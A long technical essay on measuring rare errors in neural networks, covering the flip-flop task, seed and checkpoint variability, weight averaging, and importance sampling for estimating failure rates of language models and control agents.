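A two-layer Transformer can solve the task exactly, so the errors don't come from a lack of capacity. Liu and colleagues propose two main causes, both involving how attention selects a position. For each prediction, attention scores every earlier position and turns the scores into weights that add up to one, with each weight proportional to e^score. It then uses the weights to average the information at those positions. The obvious solution to the flip-flop task is to put nearly all the weight on the last write.

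One possible cause is dilution. If the scores can only range from -s to s, the largest weight that a single position can receive among T positions is

1 / (1 + (T-1)e^(-2s))

With 512 positions, this is 98% for s = 5 but only 44% for s = 3. With 10,000 positions, it falls to 69% even for s = 5. A long enough sequence will spread the attention out, however large s is.

All three test sets use sequences of the same length, so length alone can't explain why some are harder. Liu and colleagues point out that the model can learn to discard whatever the ignored positions contribute. The average then depends only on the writes, and the last write has to outweigh the earlier ones. This is hardest in dense sequences, because they have the most writes.

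To see how large the effect can be, suppose a simplified model gives the last write 20 times as much weight as each earlier write, ignores everything else, and answers with whichever bit has more total weight. At the end of a typical sequence with 26 writes, it answers wrongly only if at least 23 of the 25 earlier writes have the opposite bit, which happens about once in 100,000 sequences. In a dense sequence with 115 writes, at least 68 of the 114 earlier writes must have the opposite bit, which happens about 2.5% of the time. In a sparse sequence with three or four writes, the model never answers wrongly. It would probably pass the in-distribution test, would certainly do well on the sparse one, and would fail the dense one badly.

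The other proposed cause is the way the model uses position. To find the last write, it has to combine two preferences, one for writes over other symbols and one for recent positions over older ones. Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Position Encoding*, analyze how these conflict. Let Δ be the amount by which a write's score exceeds that of an irrelevant symbol at the same position, and let δ be the amount by which the score falls with each step back. A write i steps back then scores lower than the most recent irrelevant symbol once

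i > Δ/δ

The model could avoid this by making δ small, but then it can hardly distinguish the later of two neighboring writes from the earlier one. For example, if Δ is 10 and the model has to find a write 500 symbols back, δ can be at most 0.02. Two writes in consecutive instructions are two symbols apart, so the later one gets only e^0.04 ≈ 1.04 times the weight of the earlier one. A strong preference for recent positions should therefore cause errors on the sparse tail, and a weak one should cause errors on the dense tail. This would fit the trade-off that appeared with longer training.

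Liu and colleagues prove a related result for a one-layer model in which the number marking a position grows steadily along the sequence. The score that a read at position T gives to position j includes a term proportional to T × j. In a long enough sequence, a positive coefficient on this term makes recent irrelevant symbols outscore a write near the start, and a negative coefficient makes a write near the start outscore a recent one. The model can work at every length only if the coefficient is exactly zero, and training is not guaranteed to produce that value.

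These analyses describe simplified models with one layer or one attention head, so they show that attention can fail in these ways, but not that it did in the six-layer models. Liu and colleagues found that trained models often spread their attention over many positions even when their answers were correct. Attention sharpening made the patterns easier to read, but some sharpened models put all their attention weight on the wrong write instruction.

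### Later architectures on the same task

Researchers have since used the flip-flop task to test designs meant to avoid these weaknesses. Golovneva and colleagues propose contextual position encoding, or CoPE, in which the model learns which symbols to count when it measures distance. If it counts only writes, the last write is always at distance one, no matter how many ignores follow it.

The researchers trained three models with different seeds and tested them on typical sequences and on sequences with longer gaps. The average error rate at longer gaps was 4.9%, compared with about 20% for two standard ways of encoding position. The main results list the error rate on typical sequences as 0.0%, but this is rounded. The appendix gives it as 0.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.06%, so at least one of the three models made errors on typical sequences.

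Golovneva and colleagues don't state the size of their test sets, and they didn't test the dense tail. Their standard models had average in-distribution error rates of 1.8% and 6.8%, whereas the converged models in the 2023 experiments made no in-distribution errors. Some of Golovneva and colleagues' models had probably not finished learning the task, in which case the comparison partly measures how fast each design learns.

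A different approach is to go back to a recurrent network. State space models, of which Mamba is the best known, carry a fixed-size memory forward like an LSTM but are faster to train. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, prove that such a model with two layers can solve the flip-flop task at any length. At each step, the model multiplies its memory by a gate and adds something new:

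new memory = gate × old memory + input

In this construction, the first layer holds the latest instruction. If that instruction was a write, the second layer sets the gate to zero and stores the new bit. Otherwise it sets the gate to one and adds nothing. The stored bit doesn't compete with other positions, so neither a long gap nor a large number of earlier writes can weaken it.

The proof concerns what a model can represent, so Sarrof and colleagues also trained a small one-layer Mamba model. After about 1,400 training steps, it reached zero error on both typical and sparse sequences. They counted a sequence as correct only if every read in it was correct. But each check used only about 1,000 randomly chosen sequences from each set, they didn't test dense sequences, and the description of the experiment doesn't include the number of runs.

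A perfect score on 1,000 sequences gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of sequences with an error. The 1,000 sparse sequences contain about 3,500 reads, so a model with an error rate of 0.0001 on sparse reads would pass this check 70% of the time. Repeated checks add some evidence, though the model changes between them. Sarrof and colleagues took this procedure from the 2023 experiments by Liu and colleagues, who used samples of about this size only to draw training curves and used 100 times as many sparse sequences for their final measurements.

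In *TRA*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for a Transformer. Their method, threshold relative attention, removes every position whose score is not above zero, then measures distance by counting only the remaining positions. This addresses both proposed causes, because irrelevant symbols get no weight and no longer add to the distance from the last write. They report 100% accuracy on all three test sets across four seeds, and believe theirs is the first Transformer to solve the task fully.

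The experiments compared nine methods under the same conditions. A sequence again counts as correct only if every read in it is correct. The table gives the average percentage of correct sequences for five of the methods.

| Method | In-distribution | Dense tail | Sparse tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 100 | 0.15 | 99.97 |
| Learned encoding of absolute position | 100 | 27.38 | 90.61 |
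| Rotary encoding (RoPE) | 100 | 100 | 72.82 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 100 | 100 | 93.4 |
| Threshold relative attention | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All nine methods scored 100% on the in-distribution test. The first and third rows also fit the idea that the way a model encodes position causes different errors on the two tails. Without a position encoding, the model has difficulty identifying the last write, so it makes errors on sequences with many writes. With rotary encoding, which is common in language models, it handles many writes but makes errors when the last write is far back.

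Per read, however, rotary encoding fails more often on the sparse tail than on the dense one. If errors are independent, its error rate is about 9% per read on sparse sequences, where it gets 72.82% of sequences right, and about 6% on dense sequences, where it gets only 0.15% right.

Opper and colleagues also report 95.1% accuracy for CoPE on the sparse tail, with a standard deviation of 4.4. This matches the 4.9% error rate and 4.4% standard deviation that Golovneva and colleagues published earlier. Opper and colleagues may have taken the figure from that paper, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

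### What the reported zeros establish

The next table compares the evidence behind these results. Its bounds are for the share of sequences with at least one error, because two of the later papers use this measure and it doesn't depend on how errors cluster.

| Result | Sequences tested | Tails | Runs | Reported error | Upper bound per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Liu and colleagues | 100,000 sparse, 3,000 dense | Both | 100 | 0 in every run | 0.00003 sparse, 0.001 dense |
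| Transformer trained on the mixture, Liu and colleagues | Same | Both | 25 | 0 in 6 runs | Same, for each of the 6 |
| CoPE, Golovneva and colleagues | Not stated | Sparse | 3 | 4.9% | None, because there were errors |
| Mamba, Sarrof and colleagues | About 1,000 per check | Sparse | Not stated | 0 | 0.003 |
| Threshold relative attention, Opper and colleagues | Not stated | Both | 4 | 0 | Unknown without the test size |

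Opper and colleagues may have used the publicly released test sets, which have 160,000 sparse and 4,000 dense sequences. If so, zero errors would bound each model's error rate at about 0.00002 on the sparse set and 0.00075 on the dense set. But they report percentages to two decimal places at most, and an average of eight wrong sequences in 160,000 would still round to 100%. Reporting the number of errors and the number of sequences would show how large the test sets were and whether the models made any errors.

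The number of training runs limits how strongly the results support a different claim, that the method reliably produces a good model. Four perfect runs out of four are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, and 100 out of 100 with a rate of up to 3%. Both papers report "100%", but only the LSTM result, with its 100 runs, is strong evidence about the next training run. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 29 perfect runs, which is practical for models that train in minutes.

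The runs also differ in how much training data they used. Opper and colleagues trained for about 20,000 steps of 64 sequences each, about 1.3 million sequences in total, which is eight times as many as the 2023 baseline. Since more training data reduced sparse errors in the earlier experiments, part of the improvement over the 2023 Transformers could come from the extra data. The comparison with the other eight methods is fairer, because they used the same basic model and the same number of steps.

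Perfect scores on both tails also did not rule out other weaknesses. Opper and colleagues built a harder task in which the model has to find the symbol just before or just after the first or last appearance of a trigger symbol. They trained on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested on lengths from 51 to 500. The Forgetting Transformer, which had scored 100% on the dense tail and 93.4% on the sparse one, got between 52% and 76% of these sequences right, depending on which symbol it had to find. Threshold relative attention scored 100% when it had to return the symbol before the last trigger, but only 95.6% for the symbol after the first one.

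## Why the last checkpoint of one training run can mislead

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Researchers often report the error rate of the last checkpoint from a single run. Another checkpoint or another run would usually give a similar error rate on typical inputs, but could give a very different one in the tails.

### Tail errors during training

Liu and colleagues tested their flip-flop models every 100 steps during the 10,000 steps of training, using the in-distribution set and the first 1,000 sequences of the sparse set. The error on the sparse sequences still rose and fell erratically after the in-distribution error had flattened out, so a tester who watched only the in-distribution curve could not have told the better checkpoints from the worse ones.

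The curves show the instability but don't measure it precisely. The 1,000 sparse sequences contain about 3,540 reads, so a model with an error rate of 0.001 would make only three or four errors. Every checkpoint got the same sequences, so a change in the count means that the model changed some of its answers. But it may have become worse on these sequences and better on others, leaving its overall error rate on FFL(0.98) unchanged. For their main results, the researchers tested the last checkpoint on the full tail sets.

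In these runs the last few checkpoints are nearly identical because the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, falls steadily to almost zero by step 10,000. If training stops while the learning rate is still high, the last checkpoint depends more on chance.

### Differences between runs

A falling learning rate doesn't remove the differences between runs. The final tail error still varied widely across the 500 baseline runs of Liu and colleagues. A tester sees more of this variation with more runs. If one run in 100 is unusually bad, there is a 78% chance that a set of 25 runs includes no bad run, while a set of 500 would include about five.

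Unequal numbers of runs can also distort comparisons. Their plots mark the lowest and highest error among 500 runs of the baseline, but among only 25 runs of each alternative. If an alternative were no different from the baseline, the best and worst of the 525 runs would each be a baseline run 95% of the time. The plots also mark the lower quartile, which gives a fairer comparison.

The seed determines both the starting weights and the training data. To separate their effects, the researchers trained 25 models in a five-by-five grid. Models in the same row shared the same data in the same order, and models in the same column shared starting weights. If only the starting weights mattered, the models in each column would have had the same training curve. The curves differed within both rows and columns, and it was not clear whether the weights or the data mattered more. A tester who repeats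 a training run should therefore change both the starting weights and the data.

Training may amplify almost any difference. An earlier experiment on image classifiers found that changing a single bit of the starting weights produced as much variation as changing the whole seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) repeated the experiment and confirmed this, but found that the result depends on the length of training.

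Runs also differ in the tails on tasks other than flip-flop and in models other than Transformers. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained 50 LSTMs with attention, using the same settings but different seeds. Each input symbol had its own alphabet, and the task was to replace the symbol with three symbols from that alphabet. Training inputs had 5 to 10 symbols, with no repeats.

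| Test inputs | Mean accuracy | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 99.85% | 99.73% | 99.88% |
| With repeated symbols | 86.67% | 45.70% | 99.85% |
| 1 to 4 symbols | 64.36% | 32.80% | 96.35% |
| 11 to 15 symbols | 32.09% | 0.15% | 97.60% |

Each set had 2,000 inputs, so the standard error of one run's accuracy is at most 1.1 percentage points, far too small to explain the differences in the last three rows. The run with the best score on long inputs had the worst on repeated symbols, and the two scores were correlated at -0.71 across all 50 runs. Choosing a seed by its score on one tail would therefore tend to give a model that does worse on the other.

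### How small changes in the weights become large failures

One explanation for the instability comes from systems that act on their own outputs. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, trained neural networks to control simulated robots, including a two-legged walker, by imitating an expert controller. During training, the network receives situations from the expert's runs, and the loss measures how far its actions are from the expert's. In use, each action the network takes helps determine the next situation, for up to 1,000 steps.

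The loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward for a complete walk swung sharply, even between consecutive training steps. When the researchers took a checkpoint that walked well and moved its weights slightly in directions training might have taken, the loss again changed smoothly and the reward erratically.

At each step, the training algorithm uses a small random batch of examples to estimate which change in the network's weights would lower the loss. A different batch would have given a slightly different change, so the weights keep jittering around a good solution. This jitter has almost no effect on a single action but can have a large effect on a long sequence of them.

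For instance, suppose the walker has drifted slightly off course, and the expert's actions would keep the deviation constant. A network with a small error multiplies the deviation by 1.01 at each step. After 1,000 steps the deviation would be about 21,000 times as large, and the walker falls over long before then. If a few more training steps change the factor to 0.99, the deviation shrinks to almost nothing. Yet both networks have the same loss, because in the expert's situations each is wrong by 1% of the deviation.

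Block and colleagues call this *gradient variance amplification*. They prove that in some systems, an error of relative size δ adds at most about Hδ² to the loss but reduces the reward over H steps by an amount that grows exponentially with Hδ.

They tried 278 changes to the training to find the cause. Other network designs, stronger regularization and unlimited new training data did not stop the swings. Much larger batches and a faster reduction of the learning rate helped. Since both reduce the noise in the weights, this is good evidence that the noise causes the swings. But they also slow training or increase the compute it needs.

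### Averaging the weights

A cheaper remedy is to average the weights over many training steps. An *exponential moving average* is a second copy of the weights, which the training program updates after each step:

new average = (1-γ) × old average + γ × latest weights

The number γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1, and a smaller value averages over more steps. The weights from k steps ago contribute a share of γ(1-γ)^k. With γ = 0.01, most of the average comes from the last few hundred steps. If the noise at each step were independent, averaging would reduce its standard deviation by about 93%. Successive weights are similar, so the actual reduction is smaller. The average doesn't affect training, which continues from the latest weights.

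Block and colleagues found that, in their control experiments, the averaged weights gave much steadier rewards than the latest weights, and averaging never made the results worse. The benefit was smaller in tasks where the reward already fluctuated little. They recommend starting the average after an initial period and reducing γ as training goes on.

The researchers found a similar effect in a language model with 270 million weights trained on children's stories. Over 23 consecutive training steps, the model continued the same opening in four different ways, although it always chose its most probable next word and the loss hardly changed. Averaging steadied the loss and produced the model with the lowest loss, without the usual reduction of the learning rate. This is weaker evidence about errors, because the researchers measured only how much the continuations differed, and a different story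 is not necessarily a worse one.

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints produces a new model, and its error rate is not the average of the checkpoints' error rates. A developer who plans to release the averaged model has to test that model.

### What applies to flip-flop reads

Flip-flop reads have no feedback of this kind because the model always receives the true string, so errors cannot grow exponentially with sequence length. If the model generated whole strings by itself, a wrong bit after a read would remain in the input, and a model that copies from earlier reads could repeat it.

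The noise in the weights does carry over, since Liu and colleagues trained on batches of only 16 sequences. This noise can also matter without feedback. Block and colleagues analyze a case with a single action, where the loss changes smoothly with the weights but the reward drops sharply once the weights are more than a small distance from their best values. They prove that if the learning rate is too high for that distance, the latest weights incur at least half the maximum penalty on average, while suitably averaged weights incur very little.

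A read has a similar threshold. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever its margin, the score for the right bit minus the score for the wrong one, is above zero. If the margins on sparse reads are normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the error rate is 0.13%. A small change in the weights that lowers every margin by 1 increases the error rate to 2.3%, and a change that raises every margin by 1 reduces it to 0.003%. If typical reads have a mean margin of 8 and the same standard deviation, their error rate stays below one in 100 billion after either change. Such changes during training would leave the in-distribution error curve flat while the sparse curve jumped up and down, as in the flip-flop experiments.

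Averaging might therefore make the tail error vary less between checkpoints, but this is untested, since Liu and colleagues did not try it. It would probably do less to reduce the differences between finished runs. The learning rate had fallen almost to zero by the end of every run, which should already have removed most of the jitter, but the tail errors remained. Starting with a higher or lower learning rate also made no significant difference to them. If a model has learned a faulty way of finding the last write, averaging its late checkpoints will probably preserve the fault.

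### Reporting the best checkpoint

When the tail error rises and falls during training, reporting the checkpoint with the lowest error instead of the last one is also a mistake, because the lowest of many measurements is low partly by luck.

Suppose a model's true error rate on sparse reads is 0.0005 at every checkpoint. An evaluation on 3,540 reads then has 1.8 errors on average, and has none with probability e^-1.77, or about 0.17. If errors are independent from one evaluation to the next, the chance that all of 100 evaluations have at least one error is 0.83^100, or less than one in 100 million. The best score so far is then nearly certain to be zero, even though the model never improved.

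The actual curves don't meet the assumption of fresh reads, since every evaluation used the same 1,000 sequences. If the model also failed on the same reads every time, the chance of a best score of zero would stay at 17%. The true chance is probably between 17% and the figure for fresh reads, because the weights change gradually. If the 100 evaluations were equivalent to ten independent ones, the chance would be 85%.

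In their plots, Liu and colleagues highlight the lowest error so far in each run, which makes the models look better than they are. Most of the runs shown still never reached zero error, so this bias doesn't undermine their conclusion that Transformers are unreliable on the sparse tail.

A tester can avoid this problem by choosing the checkpoint on one set of sequences and reporting its error rate on another. The tester could choose on the first 1,000 sparse sequences and report on the other 99,000, which contain about 350,000 reads. The checkpoint chosen in the example above would make about 175 errors on those reads, enough to estimate its true error rate.

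Choosing among checkpoints can still produce a better model if their error rates really differ. Suppose half of them have an error rate of 0.0001 and the other half 0.002. A checkpoint with the lower rate has a 70% chance of a perfect score on 3,540 reads, while one with the higher rate has less than a 0.1% chance. A checkpoint with a perfect score is therefore almost certainly one of the better ones. Even a better checkpoint would make about 35 errors on the second set, because its error rate is 0.0001, not zero.

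If there is no second set, the tester can raise the upper bound. A checkpoint with error rate p gets a perfect score on n independent reads with probability about e^(-np). Among 100 checkpoints, the chance that at least one with an error rate of p or more gets a perfect score is at most 100 × e^(-np). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of ln(2,000)/n, or about 7.6/n, instead of the usual 3/n. For 3,540 reads, the bound is 0.0021 instead of 0.00085. It holds even if all the evaluations use the same sequences.

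Choosing a checkpoint by its in-distribution performance avoids the bias in the tail score, but it can change which method appears better. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) trained small recurrent networks to keep a running total modulo 5 on sequences of up to 40 numbers, and tested them on sequences of 80. Their main results come from the last checkpoint, after 40,000 steps. They also report results for the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at length 40, which they chose without using scores on longer sequences.

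| Accuracy at length 80, seven runs each | Last checkpoint | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, mean | 69.2% | 74.9% |
| New attention method, mean | 70.8% | 71.8% |
| Baseline, standard deviation | 22.4 points | 20.2 points |
| New attention method, standard deviation | 8.3 points | 11.0 points |

The new method has the higher mean at the last checkpoint and the lower mean at the chosen one, but neither ordering is well supported. In comparisons of runs with the same seed, the new method leads by 1.6 points at the last checkpoint (standard error 6.4) and trails by 3.2 points at the chosen one (standard error 5.3).

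Goo and colleagues claim a smaller spread between runs, not a higher mean, and the spread is smaller under both rules. But seven runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the results are normally distributed, its 95% interval extends from about 0.6 to 2.2 times the estimate. The baseline also shows again that a run's in-distribution score is a poor guide to its score on longer sequences. All seven runs scored at least 98% at length 40, but their scores at length 80 ranged from 33% to 87%.

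### Real differences and test noise

Two runs can get different scores even if the models are equally good, because a test set is only a sample. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, to see how much of the variation between runs is real. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

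Almost all of this variation between runs was noise. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the best quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The single best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. A developer who retrained this classifier many times and kept the highest-scoring run would have gained almost no accuracy.

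Jordan also derives a formula for the real variation. Let V be the variance of the test error between runs, n the number of test items, and ε_i the share of runs that get item i wrong. If errors on different items were independent across runs, V would equal Σ ε_i(1-ε_i)/n². Any excess comes from runs that are better or worse in general, so the variance of the true error rates is estimated by

n/(n-1) × [V - Σ ε_i(1-ε_i)/n²]

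If errors were independent, the standard deviation on CIFAR-10 would have been 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. According to the formula, real differences with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points account for the small excess.

There were two exceptions: unstable training, and a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model from 2018, on a small task 1,000 times, the observed standard deviation was 2.24 points, and the real standard deviation estimated with the formula was 2.08 points. For classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation images and, for reasons Jordan doesn't know, 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object.

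The flip-flop tails belong to this second kind, so large real differences between runs are less surprising there. The full sparse set is also big enough to detect them. A model with an error rate of 0.001 would make about 354 errors on it, with a standard deviation of 19 if the errors are independent. Even if clustering tripled the standard deviation, sampling noise couldn't explain a tenfold difference between two runs.

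### How many runs, and how many sequences for each

To estimate how often a training method produces a faulty model, the tester counts training runs the same way as scored predictions. A run counts as a failure if its model makes any error on the two tail sets. The LSTM had no failures in 100 runs, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 3%, as before. The Transformer trained on the mixture failed in 19 of 25 runs, so its upper bound is 89%.

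If the aim is to estimate the average error rate of the models that a method produces, the tester has to divide the budget between training more models and testing each one longer. With R runs and m independent tests of each, the variance of the estimate is

(B + v/m) / R

where B is the variance of the true error rates between runs, and v is the variance of a single test result, which is close to the error rate when errors are rare. More tests per run reduce only v/m, while more runs reduce the whole expression. If training a model costs C and each test costs c, the best number of tests per run is

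m = √(v/B × C/c)

The flip-flop experiments provide realistic costs. A baseline run took about ten minutes, and Liu and colleagues estimate that evaluation during training took up about a fifth of the computing time. The 100 evaluations covered 200,000 sequences in total, which implies a speed of roughly 100,000 sequences a minute. That leaves eight minutes for training. Suppose the average error rate on sparse reads is 0.001, with a standard deviation between runs that is just as large. A budget of ten hours could then buy any of these combinations:

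| Runs | Sparse sequences per run | Standard error, as a share of the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 million | 100% |
| 10 | 5.2 million | 32% |
| 50 | 400,000 | 14% |
| 73 | 22,000 | 12% |

The single run gives a very precise error rate for one model but hardly any information about the method. The tester couldn't calculate the 100% in the first row, because one run provides no estimate of B. By the formula, the best number is about 15,000 sequences per run, close to the last row. If the average rate and the standard deviation were both 100 times lower, the best number would be about 150,000 sequences for each of 63 runs.

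Showing that the method reliably produces good models takes a minimum number of both training runs and test sequences. Suppose a tester wants to show that fewer than 5% of runs produce a model with a sparse error rate above 0.00001. Each model then has to answer about 300,000 reads without an error, which takes about 85,000 sequences, and these should be new for each model. If every bad model failed this test, 59 perfect runs in a row would be enough. Since a bad model can pass up to 5% of the time, the tester needs 62 perfect runs, or about nine hours of computing at the speeds above.

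### Judging a method and judging a model

All of these calculations concern a training method, so the claim is about runs that nobody has done yet. The tester should decide in advance how to choose the checkpoint, include the runs that went badly, and report the number of runs along with the size of the test.

A developer who is about to release one model, however, needs to know how often that model fails, and the error rates of other runs don't change that. The whole test budget should then go to that model, in the exact form users will receive, including any averaging or compression of the weights.

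The developer may also train several models and release the best one. With the mixture recipe, if 24% of runs pass the tail tests, 11 runs give a 95% chance of at least one that passes. If the true share is only 11%, the lowest value compatible with the results, the same chance requires 26 runs. The chosen model then needs a test on new sequences, for the same reason a chosen checkpoint does. The error rate on that test would fairly describe the released model but not the recipe, which failed in most of its runs.

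The recipe's failure rate matters again when the developer retrains the model, for instance to add new data. The new version comes from a new run, so a good result for the old version doesn't show that the new one will be as reliable in the tails.

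## Searching for failure-prone inputs and correcting for the search

When testers don't know where a model fails, they can use an algorithm that searches for failures, samples more inputs like the ones it finds, and corrects for the oversampling with importance weights. This can save many tests. But if the algorithm misses some failures, the estimated error rate will be too low and still look precise.

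### The ideal proposal

Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the task distribution, f(x) the chance that the model gets x wrong, and μ the overall error rate. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the best proposal distribution is

q*(x) = p(x) f(x) / μ

The ideal sampling distribution, q*, contains only inputs on which the model errs, in their real proportions. Every draw has the same importance weight, p(x)/q*(x) = μ, where μ is the error rate, so a single draw would give the error rate exactly. However, as *Metamodel-based importance sampling for the simulation of rare events* (2011) points out, the formula for q* has the unknown μ in its denominator. A tester could draw from q* without knowing μ by running ordinary tests and keeping the failures, but this would save no tests, since each failure would take 10,000 tests on average at an error rate of 0.0001.

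*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) proves that if the model's answers are partly random, the best proposal is instead proportional to p(x)√f(x). Without the square root, sampling in proportion to p(x)f(x) has exactly the same variance as ordinary sampling if every input has some chance of failing, however small. It produces many more failures, but the occasional failure on a reliable input has such a large weight that the advantage disappears. Neyman allocation has the same square root for the same reason.

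### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method adjusts its proposal toward the ideal one in steps, using the failures found so far. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that engineers have used it to estimate the failure probability of aircraft collision avoidance systems. Kim, Gu and colleagues were the first to apply it to language models, in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026).

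They use templates for math problems, in which names and numbers are parameters with a fixed list of possible values. The proposal gives each parameter its own probabilities, independent of the others. The method works as follows:

1. Draw N inputs, at first with all values equally likely, and keep the ones the model gets wrong. If there are none, draw again.
2. For each parameter, calculate the share of failures that have each value, counting every failure by its importance weight. Without the weights, a value would gain probability just because the method had sampled it more often.
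3. Move each probability a tenth of the way towards that share.
4. Repeat this for ten rounds.
5. Mix the original distribution back in, so that a fraction λ of the draws (10%, 30% or 50%) are ordinary ones.
6. Draw inputs from the mixture and estimate the error rate with importance weights.

The fifth step limits the weights. Each input has at least λ times its original probability in the mixture, so no weight can exceed 1/λ, which is 10 when λ is 10%. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommended this to make importance sampling more reliable.

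As an example, suppose a template has one parameter with 20 equally likely values, and one of them, A, causes 81% of the failures.

| | Value A | Other 19 values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 5% | 95% |
| Error rate | 1.62% | 0.02% |
| Contribution to overall error rate | 0.00081 | 0.00019 |
| Share of inputs in the final proposal | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| Importance weight | 0.10 | 1.88 |

A first round of 10,000 inputs produces about ten failures, eight of them with value A. The method then raises the probability of A from 5% to 0.1 × 81% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.6%. If later rounds also match their expected results, this probability reaches 54.5% after ten rounds, and mixing in 10% ordinary draws lowers it to 49.6%. A final test of 10,000 inputs then produces about 80 failures with A and one without. Weighting each failure with A by 0.10 and the other by 1.88 gives an estimated failure rate of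 (80 × 0.10 + 1 × 1.88)/10,000, or about 0.001, which is correct.

The final test has eight times as many failures as an ordinary one, but it is only as precise as an ordinary test of about 23,000 inputs. Each failure outside A has as much weight in the estimate as 19 failures with A, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the test includes none, one or two of them. Even the best possible proposal would reduce the number of inputs needed by only a factor of 2.6 here. The factor would be about 10 if A caused 99% of the failures, and 20 if it caused all of them. The savings therefore depend mainly on what fraction of failures lie outside the region the search found.

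### The experiment with math templates

Kim and colleagues built nine templates from GSM8K, a standard set of school math problems, with about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered every version 16 to 40 times. The researchers then simulated a majority vote by drawing 4 to 24 of these answers at random, and counted a wrong majority or a tie as a failure.

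Most failures shared a single parameter value in the examples they highlight:

| Model | Problem | Value | Share of failures | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | Sugar and water in a given ratio | 1 (cups of water) | 86% | Converts cups to teaspoons |
| gpt-oss-20b | Number of blue golf balls | 2/7 (share that is blue) | 82% | Calculates 84 × 2/7 as 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Yearly fruit harvest | 35 (units of land) | 81% | Gets 35 × 43 wrong |

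The first mistake may be partly due to the question, which combines teaspoons of sugar and cups of water into a single total.

The largest reduction in the number of inputs needed, compared with ordinary sampling, was 156-fold, for Gemini on the harvest problem with 16 votes. With λ at 10%, the median reduction over the 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes was just under 3-fold. The largest reduction was 17-fold for Qwen and less than 7-fold for gpt-oss at any λ. In a few cases the method needed slightly more inputs than ordinary sampling.

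In the harvest problem, the saving also depended on which failures remained after voting. With 8 votes it was only 2.75-fold. The published distributions imply that about 81% of failures involved 35 units of land with 8 votes, and about 99% with 16. More votes remove occasional random mistakes and leave the multiplication that the model regularly gets wrong. But most people use models without voting, and voting changes the error rate. Qwen's error rate on one template fell from 0.15% with 4 votes to 0.06% with 16. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well for single answers.

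The savings are somewhat optimistic in other ways. Kim and colleagues counted them only for test sizes at which 98% to 100% of their intervals contained the right answer, which they knew from a billion simulated draws. A tester who doesn't know the answer can't select reliable test sizes this way. They also counted only the larger of the search and the final test as the total number of inputs, because the estimate can reuse draws from the search. Running the two separately would take up to twice as many inputs. And with only about 100,000 versions of a template, a tester could run them all, so the method is for tasks with too many inputs to list.

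On the first template, with 16 votes, the estimated error rate was 0.0254% for gpt-oss, 0.0328% for Gemini and 0.0614% for Qwen. All three are more than 99.9% accurate, yet Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss. The 99% intervals extend at most 0.002 percentage points on either side of the estimates, so the difference is clear. Ordinary testing could also have detected it with about 53,000 inputs per model.

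None of the measured error rates is near 0.001%, the rate for "five nines" (99.999% accuracy). The lowest is 0.017%, and the highest, for Qwen on a problem about dice, is 12.5%. Ten of the 27 pairs of model and template had no failures with 8 votes, so they are the most likely to reach five nines. Kim and colleagues left nine of them out of the main results and give savings for the tenth, a Qwen pair, only with 4 votes. The paper gives the ten pairs an upper bound of 0.00053% on the error rate, which would be correct if its million draws were independent tests. But the draws reuse stored answers to about 100,000 inputs, and repeating an answer adds no evidence. Counting each input as one test raises the bound to 0.0053%.

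The method needs failures to start from. At an error rate of 0.001%, a round of 100,000 inputs contains no failures 37% of the time, which leaves the proposal unchanged. A round with one failure shifts every parameter towards that input's values, including values unrelated to the mistake.

The traditional version of the method avoids this problem by using a continuous score. It adapts the proposal to the inputs that come closest to failing, then raises the threshold in stages until it reaches actual failures. A right-or-wrong mark alone doesn't show how close an input came to failing, but a flip-flop tester could use the margin between the scores for the right and wrong bits, if that margin shrinks gradually on the way to an error.

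### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues had only pass-or-fail results, and their failures were far rarer. They tested neural networks that controlled a simulated car, which failed by hitting a wall, and a simulated human figure, which failed by falling over. After about 300,000 training runs, the typical human figure fell in about one run in 110,000. The researchers ruled out the cross-entropy method because collecting enough falls for a useful proposal would have taken many more runs than training did.

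Instead, they trained a second network on failures from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often. It predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions, which are the shape of the track or the position of the joints. To estimate the error rate, the tester draws ordinary starting conditions, keeps each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure chance, and corrects with importance weights. Only the ratios between predictions matter, because making every prediction ten times too high leaves the proposal distribution unchanged.

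| | Car | Human figure |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure, ordinary testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
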